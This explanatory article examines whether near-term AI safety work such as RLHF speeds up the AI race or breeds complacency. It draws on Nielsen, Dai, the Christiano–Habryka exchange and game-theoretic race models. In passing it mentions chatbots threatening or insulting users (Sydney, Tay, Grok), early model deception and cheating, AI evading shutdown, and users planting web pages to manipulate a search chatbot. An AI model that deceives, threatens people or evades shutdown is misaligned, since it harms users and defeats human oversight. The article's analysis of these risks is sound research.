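# Does near-term AI safety work speed up the AI race and breed complacency about long-term risk?

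## What the argument says and what counts as near-term safety work

Near-term AI safety work is research, testing and rule-making aimed at the faults and misuse of AI systems that exist now or will exist soon. Long-term risk is the risk that much more capable AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people who fear such a catastrophe welcome near-term work, but others argue that it can backfire. They say that making today's systems safer makes AI more valuable, which intensifies competition between the companies that build it, and that it also reassures people who should stay worried.

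The most familiar near-term safety work is training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task.) He grants that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have had some success in training their models to refuse such requests. Before releasing a model, developers also ask it for dangerous help or set it tasks on which it could cheat, and use the results to help decide whether to retrain it, add safeguards or hold it back. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, an early framework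 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tied one of its danger levels to AI that can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown indefinitely. Writing such a framework is near-term work because staff apply it to each new model, but this danger level clearly describes a long-term risk.

### What the two labels run together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) traced this kind of confusion to the labels. Writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once, sometimes within a single definition. For instance, Miles Brundage's guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table places one project, training a chatbot to refuse Nielsen's cultist, on all four.

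| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end | Refusing the cultist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems | Near-term: developers do this to models already on sale |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future | Mostly near-term: an attack could follow soon after a release |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Uncertain or speculative problems | Long-term: no one has yet caused a pandemic with AI's help |
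| Extremity | Harms of any size | Especially large harms | Long-term: the virus could kill a large part of humanity |

The project is near-term by capabilities and long-term by extremity, and a quarrel over which it really is would be a quarrel about words.

A near-term capability could also have a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices perpetuated by today's algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality. They classified most of their own research as roughly this kind, and worried that researchers who bundle the dimensions together would neglect it. Bundling also leads opponents to misread each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon.

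The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have since become even less reliable guides to timing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that bias and discrimination, the standard "near-term" problems, will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has said human extinction is a risk within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bengio also thinks several dangers that were until recently theoretical are now appearing in existing systems. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. "Long-term risk" is therefore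 best understood as a kind of event, regardless of when it might happen.

Capabilities are the dimension that matters most for the claim that safety work backfires. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting people and one that stops its chatbot from helping with viruses prevent harms of very different sizes, but both have improved a product they can sell this year.

### Two ways the work could backfire

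People who make the argument often mix two lines of reasoning, and it helps to write them out separately. The race chain goes like this:

- R1. Near-term safety work makes AI systems more useful and more acceptable.
- R2. That raises the commercial and strategic value of AI.
- R3. Higher value makes rival developers hurry and take less care.
- R4. The risk this adds exceeds the risk that the work removes.

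R3 is a claim about race dynamics, in which each developer goes faster or takes less care because its rivals might get there first.

Nielsen defends the whole chain. His target is alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, and his main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies provide it when customers, governments and investors reward it, and he argues that it makes superintelligence easier to develop commercially. He thinks the market does not supply protection against the spread of cheap and catastrophic technologies that a superintelligence could help someone discover. This is also his reason for accepting R4. If the danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it, then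 an AI that obeys its owner perfectly is still dangerous, and work that brings it sooner does harm that better obedience cannot offset.

R4 compares two quantities, and one can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion. A reader who thinks that humans losing control is the main danger will judge this comparison differently, because alignment work reduces that danger. The comparison also depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the work in question. If some other technique would have made chatbots presentable six months later, the work accounts for only six months of acceleration.

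The complacency chain runs through what people believe:

- C1. Near-term safety work produces successes that people can see.
- C2. People read those successes as evidence about later, more capable systems.
- C3. The successes are poor evidence about later systems.
- C4. So people prepare less, or permit more, than they should.

Complacency here means taking too little care because one underestimates the risk. The argument depends heavily on C3. If it were false, people who relaxed after a run of good results would be reasonably learning from experience.

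Neither chain depends on the other. A company with no competitors could still grow complacent, and rivals who saw the danger accurately could still race because each judged that holding back alone would only let someone else win. Evidence that developers are well informed therefore doesn't refute the race chain, nor does evidence of mild competition refute the complacency chain.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, draws on both concerns. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or commonly overlooked, so leaders may go ahead without having solved them. If researchers solve the legible problems, leaders lose their visible reason to wait, release comes sooner, and less time remains to solve the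 illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone concerned with extinction, and that making illegible problems legible is worth almost as much as solving them.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that leaders wait for problems to be solved before releasing AI systems. One commenter on Dai's essay noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders press on despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems brings release forward only a little, though it may still reduce the harm.

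People can also take more risk because an activity has become safer, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver who fits better brakes may drive faster, knowing exactly what the brakes can do. Unlike complacency, risk compensation does not require a false belief. Accurate information about the danger is therefore a remedy for complacency, but it gives this driver no reason to slow down.

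Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer a story about a rock climber that shows how little false belief has to do with it. A watcher is certain that the climber will fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and take her higher, but it will not prevent the fall, and what would have been a few broken bones becomes a death. Whatever she believes about her chances, the chalk need not change it. The three philosophers then give an argument of the same form about AI:

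1. A serious safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. This version of the argument does not involve rivals, so it would apply even if there were only one developer.

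Cappelen and his co-authors find the conclusion highly implausible and ask which premise to reject. An optimist denies that failure is certain, arguing that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Someone who favours mitigation denies that a later failure must be worse, arguing that we can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. What they call a holist considers the wider consequences of the first failure, such as the lessons people draw from it. Cappelen and his colleagues find difficulties with all three replies. For example, safety measures depend on fallible people, and near-perfect safety requires fine control, which destruction does not. Still, the choice of chalk favours the argument, because a rope would also let the climber go higher but would catch her if she fell. The analogy cannot settle whether near-term safety work is more like chalk or rope.

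Defenders of near-term work reply that it produces evidence and skills that will be needed for harder problems later. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF and held that aligning current models is a prerequisite for aligning stronger ones. Defenders add that testing and rule-making build the institutions needed to restrain dangerous development when that becomes necessary.

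### How the two camps formed

The division between near-term and long-term concerns is older than the backfire argument. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the first decades of AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that a machine able to improve itself could leave human intelligence far behind. After early predictions of human-level AI failed, the field entered a slump known as an AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Talk of superhuman machines became slightly disreputable. Baum uses "presentists" for people who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" for those who wanted to focus on radically transformative future AI.

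Two developments in the 2010s set presentists and futurists against each other. Deep learning began to produce systems that worked, which gave presentists more to study and made the futurists' projections more plausible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also led people to take the futurists seriously. In the backlash that followed, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in 2016 that such fears distracted from the discrimination that engineers were already building into algorithms. Research communities formed around the two sets of concerns, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to the middle of that decade.

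Proposals to reconcile the two sides came quickly. Baum wanted to distinguish instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for the good of society, whether they worried about the near or long term. The second group could promote better professional norms, do technical research that applies to any AI, and press for policy, where work on near-term rules would train officials and scholars for later ones. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that research directions and policies chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people focused on the present could use the other side's forecasting. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from legal theory the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why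 it is right. For example, a presentist and a futurist might both support an AI policy, one to reduce bias and the other to reduce the risk of extinction.

Good relations between safety and ethics researchers did not last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers sharply criticised it for overlooking harms that AI companies were already causing. Co-authorship also shows some distance between the fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. However, they sorted papers by keyword, and they classed just over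 half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. Since a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement, much of that 95.4% may be ordinary specialisation.

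The dispute over backfire is a different one, within the safety camp. Nielsen and Dai both take extinction seriously, as do the colleagues they criticise. Baum's reconciliation does not apply to this dispute, because he assumed that researchers who try to benefit society tend to do more good than harm. He thought this assumption was reasonable, but Nielsen and Dai reject it for much of the work on today's systems.

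## How making AI better behaved makes it more valuable

RLHF is the best-documented test of the race chain's first two premises, that near-term safety work makes AI more useful and acceptable (R1) and so more valuable (R2). Paul Christiano developed it because he worried about future systems far more capable than any that existed, and five years later it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Few people now deny that RLHF made chatbots better products, but there is disagreement about how much it contributed and how much later the same products would have arrived without it.

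### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the internet. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it does not reliably do what anyone asks. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, wrote the story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps in that training:

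1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model gave several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any answer a score.
3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

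The reward model makes the method affordable because it scores answers in place of the contractors. In the third step, the language model was trained on 31,000 prompts without a person rating any of the answers.

The gap between two scores is a prediction about what people will prefer. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

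Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual rankings as probable as possible. In the third step the language model does not simply chase the highest score, since it might then drift into odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Instead it maximises

r(answer) − β log(p_new / p_old)

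Here p_new is the probability that the current model gives the answer, p_old is the probability that the model from the first step gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

This procedure moves a model towards whatever the raters reward, which need not be safety. Ouyang and colleagues had to decide what that should be. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. They asked contractors to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

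### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with very capable systems, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate. Most researchers he spoke to took no interest in these deeper difficulties because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. Christiano wanted to remove that more mundane objection.

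At OpenAI in 2017, he and his colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes their method, in which a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from these choices. They acknowledged that Wilson and colleagues had published a very similar method in 2012. The new method worked with deep learning and took little human time. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

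Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a team to apply the method to language models. The team completed its first project in 2019, and Christiano later took over as its leader. Some of its members began adapting the results for OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano had left the company by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022.

InstructGPT is long obsolete, but its results remain the clearest evidence for R1. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. The extra training for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.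 Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers set.

The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to work from a given text (21% of cases versus 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased. OpenAI had mostly made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to produce harmful text.

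RLHF is therefore less typical of near-term safety work than its fame suggests. Training a model to do what users ask gives them a better product almost by definition. But checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no benefit most customers would notice, and it may delay a release. Publishing the test might still reassure governments and cautious businesses, but RLHF's success is weak evidence that it would.

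In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers and investors and easier for governments to accept. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. They said they could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster. Nielsen contrasts ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be a minor news story.

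### Estimates of the speed-up

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that someone else would have developed it by the time it became important. He compared holding back useful alignment work to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new taxes.

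Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

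After Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka explained how he had reached it. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. He assumed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explained about half of this variation. Products would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% on Habryka's definition.

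They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and so would have three to five times the effect. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition.

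| Estimate by | Source of the speed-up | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | The decision to release ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |

These are all guesses about different things, and only the last is about the safety research itself. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his figures would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks of acceleration. Estimating the counterfactual acceleration would require subtracting whatever another technique, or another inventor of RLHF, would have achieved.

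Even a few days is a lot for one person. Christiano guessed that his work had put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. Besides the lost time, Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the labs then in the lead.

### Could ChatGPT have done without RLHF?

Christiano thought OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT only on examples of good conversations, as in the first step of InstructGPT's training, with very similar results. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to try, it was an assistant for the general public where earlier models had been tools for software developers, and its underlying model was much better than GPT-3, progress that most people had not noticed. Habryka replied that examples alone would have given OpenAI much less control over the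 chatbot, especially over its tendency to say controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

Ouyang and colleagues had compared the two methods directly. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model 73% of the time over a model of the same size with only the supervised training. This clear advantage is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well, although it doesn't measure how many customers would have avoided the supervised model. On a test of toxic language, the supervised model did best, but raters liked its answers least, and the researchers suspected that many of them were very short or garbled.

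Microsoft seemed to provide a natural experiment in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon began insulting and threatening users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the best available alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could profitably sell. Branwen added that a model's average score on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it will respond to people who try to make it misbehave, and a large company has to worry about those people.

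Sydney is weak evidence that only RLHF could have prevented its bad behaviour, though. Another participant in the discussion believed that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find. The episode better supports the more general claim that bad behaviour makes a chatbot less valuable.

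### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano said he had never doubted that others would eventually develop RLHF. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, on his own. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka said the only other company that had set up RLHF before ChatGPT was Anthropic, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wanted an example of a team that had set up RLHF with no connection to Christiano.

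The earlier research favours Christiano on this point. Wilson and colleagues had published a similar method in 2012, so the basic idea was publicly available. The later spread of RLHF is weaker evidence, because developers that adopted it after ChatGPT's release had already seen what RLHF could do.

If others would have built RLHF a year later, Christiano's work on it deserves less credit as well as less blame. It sped up AI by at most the effect of having RLHF a year earlier, and any safety benefit also came only a year early. Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF had defended it to him by saying that the work might well not happen without them. Christiano argued that starting early on RLHF let researchers start early on the harder methods that build on it. He conceded that most of those methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, and that researchers could have waited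 for others to build RLHF while working on approaches better suited to small models.

Christiano returned to the question in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He now said plainly that some degree of alignment makes AI "much more usable" and so contributes to every harm that usable AI can do, such as helping an authoritarian government manage with fewer willing human supporters. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. He still defended alignment research, arguing that it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He argued that someone who wanted to slow AI down should restrict computing power or the most capable models first, because neglecting alignment is one of the most harmful ways to gain time.

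Christiano also explained to Patel when alignment research could do net harm. If the only benefit of slower progress were more time for alignment research, it would make no sense to give up that research to slow progress. The research can do net harm only if the world is using the time to prepare in other ways, such as making policy or getting ready for authoritarian misuse. He believed the world was doing some of this, but not enough to change his conclusion.

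### Market-supplied safety

Michael Nielsen thinks those other preparations matter most. In 2023 he was torn over what he described as an "alignment dilemma". Practical work on alignment might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, or it might hasten disaster with little or no improvement in the odds. By 2025 he had largely decided against such work. He saw alignment as market-supplied safety, which companies would pay for anyway, and thought it brought superintelligence sooner without stopping dangerous technologies from spreading.

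Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that markets supply safety well when a failure harms customers immediately and they can see where the harm came from. Airlines lose money when planes crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers. When a chatbot insults its users, the harm is immediate and easy to trace, and Nielsen says the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay helped give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop RLHF and similar techniques.

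The origins of RLHF fit this account only partly. Christiano began writing about the approach a year before Tay, out of concern for much more powerful systems, and by his own account his team was working on RLHF before it mattered much commercially. Companies adopted it once it worked, but market demand did not create it. Alignment researchers who want to avoid safety work that the market will supply therefore have a hard time judging which projects to avoid, because a project no company wants today may be part of every product in five years.

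Nielsen expects alignment work beyond RLHF to bring superintelligence sooner too, because each new generation of more capable models will need better alignment techniques to remain acceptable to consumers and governments. If he is right, a speedup of a few weeks from one technique understates the effect of the whole field. But the discount for replaceability would also apply to each later technique, and it would probably be larger now that companies know what alignment is worth to them.

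His claim that alignment cannot stop dangerous technologies from spreading rests on how easily people can remove safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, has a similar weakness. Its training data excluded viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, so it was very poor at generating viruses that could infect people. But its makers released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could give it this ability with further training. Researchers would have a legitimate reason to do this, because gene therapy needs viruses that can infect human cells.

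Both examples involve models that anyone can download, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to retrain it for a terrorist. Nielsen answers that other people will build their own models, since military organisations will want fewer restrictions and costs fall quickly. By 2023, small open-source groups could already outdo GPT-3 on modest budgets. He compares aligning a single AI system to making matches "safe", when societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire services, on which the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

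An individual alignment researcher does not necessarily do harm. If companies will always hire someone to do the work, one person who refuses will hardly slow them down, and the main drawback of accepting is that the person could have done something more useful. Yet Nielsen also believes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similar disaster more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong. His belief can be true only if their work was hard to replace, which is less likely the better the market supplies alignment. The charge therefore fits people who developed a technique before companies wanted it better than people who now improve one that every company uses.

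Nielsen discussed objections to his argument in a postscript of June 2025. Some readers thought he wanted uncontrolled AI. He replied that alignment is only one part of making superintelligence safe for humanity, just as strong arms are only one part of swimming well. A swimmer who treats strong arms as the goal will end up as a weightlifter. The researcher Steve Byrnes raised a harder objection. He argued that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, almost everything will depend on what it is trying to do, so alignment really will be the goal. Nielsen partly conceded the point. He thought alignment work had probably made such an outcome less likely to happen at all, but also likely to come sooner if it did, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

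Nielsen admits that he doesn't know what would work instead, but he suggests judging projects by whether they make AI companies more central and powerful or build capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. Improving a company's chatbot fails this test, while screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, passes. Work on distant dangers gets no special credit. Research at an AI company on how to control superintelligence could fail, while an official's work on rules for this year's models could pass. Nielsen recognises that many cases will be unclear, because people who work on governance and defence increasingly need AI themselves and so strengthen the companies that sell it.

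### When safety pays for itself

People who expect developers to build very powerful AI whatever happens can find the story of RLHF encouraging. Their reasoning starts with the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. If the tax is high, careful developers fall behind and others ignore the safety method. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the tax for this reason. RLHF initially made their models worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. The team recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in some of the original next-word training, and presented the result as good news for RLHF as a low-tax technique.

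*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, goes further, arguing that the best safety methods would make a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF. It quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that alignment training improved its large models, though models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. When a safety method has a negative tax, meaning that it improves capability, even a company with no interest in safety has to adopt it to keep up. A follow-up, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), compares this with Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that switched to renewable electricity because wind and solar offered lower and more stable costs.

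The follow-up lists ten recent studies in which alignment techniques also improved performance. Several are mainly about performance. In one, feedback on each step of a model's reasoning made it better at hard mathematics problems, and in another, a model combined and refined its own draft answers to solve planning tasks. Users want correct answers, but anyone who fears faster AI progress could cite the same studies as evidence that alignment work contributes to it. The essay also calls for public funding of neglected alignment research, the kind of work its authors' company, AE Studio, does. One reader asked whether officials could tell safety research from capabilities research that companies had relabelled to win subsidies.

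Whether competition spreads safety also depends on what customers want, and neither essay has data on how they choose between models. Nearly everyone likes a model that follows instructions and gets its facts right, but one commenter on the 2024 essay noted that users often complain about refusals. The commenter doubted that a company would lose any capability by training its model to be helpful without also training it to be harmless. Companies also seem able to make different choices about what to filter, as xAI has with Grok. Nielsen treats Grok as a partial exception to the lesson of Tay, since xAI uses RLHF and content filters but tunes them differently, perhaps to attract users who think of themselves as edgier. Competition may have spread RLHF to every major developer, but each still decides which behavior to reward.

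Another commenter questioned the essay's optimism, pointing out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe form of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) remained harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The essay's authors accepted the distinction and said they hoped for techniques strong enough to steer developers towards the safe kind. RLHF has not done that, and they doubt it will work on much more capable systems. Companies could adopt every profitable alignment technique and still build the dangerous kind first.

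## How a valuable prize leads rivals to hurry

Safety work that raises the value of AI speeds up a race only if higher value makes rival developers hurry and take less care (premise R3). Researchers have tested R3 mostly with mathematical models, and in most of them rivals cut corners when winning is much better than losing. It is less clear that making AI safer widens that gap.

### A race between two teams

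*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

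A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know this. A is 0.3 ahead, so whatever safety level s A chooses, B can win by choosing a level slightly below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − e)s. B leaves A alone only if

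s − 0.3 ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ 0.3 / e

With an enmity of 1, A can keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, A can keep a level of 0.6, and the chance is 40%. A wins in both cases, but the outcome is dangerous because B is close behind.

The size of the prize matters here only through enmity. If AI became twice as valuable to winners and losers alike, both sides of B's calculation would double and nobody would behave differently. But if its value doubled only for the winner, a loser who used to get half as much as the winner would get a quarter as much, and enmity would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A's safety level would fall to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%. So in this model, R3 holds when the added value goes mainly to the winner, but not when everyone shares it.

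*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same logic to make the race safer. It considers a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose that enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and firms value donated money 60% as much as money they keep. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 70% to 52%.

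More teams usually mean more danger, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the danger. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
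| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same moderate level of care. Once they know more, those that are in a close contest or have little capability see how much they could gain by taking less care.

The model also shows how safety work could calm a race. When every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends on how much precautions slow a team down as well as on enmity. Halving that slowdown would exactly offset a doubling of enmity. Work that makes AI more valuable and reduces the slowdown can therefore both raise and lower the risk, and R3 describes only one of these effects.

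### Three labs and a common rule

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses once, and the model does not cover how long the race lasts. The economist Li Gan (2026) modelled this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety, divides the rest between capability research and serving customers, and keeps that division throughout.

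Speed is dangerous in this model because safety knowledge takes time to build up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that moves slowly spends longer with dangerous systems but understands them better, and with Gan's figures, the better understanding lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

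A common rule is a limit on development that binds every competing developer. Gan's version sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their joint expected value. The labs would take 69 months to get through takeoff under this rule, compared with 18 months when they race.

The difference has two causes. The first is that the labs are competing for a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5, so each lab gains by speeding up alone, though none would improve its odds if all sped up together. The second is that a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three companies, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when deciding how fast to go.

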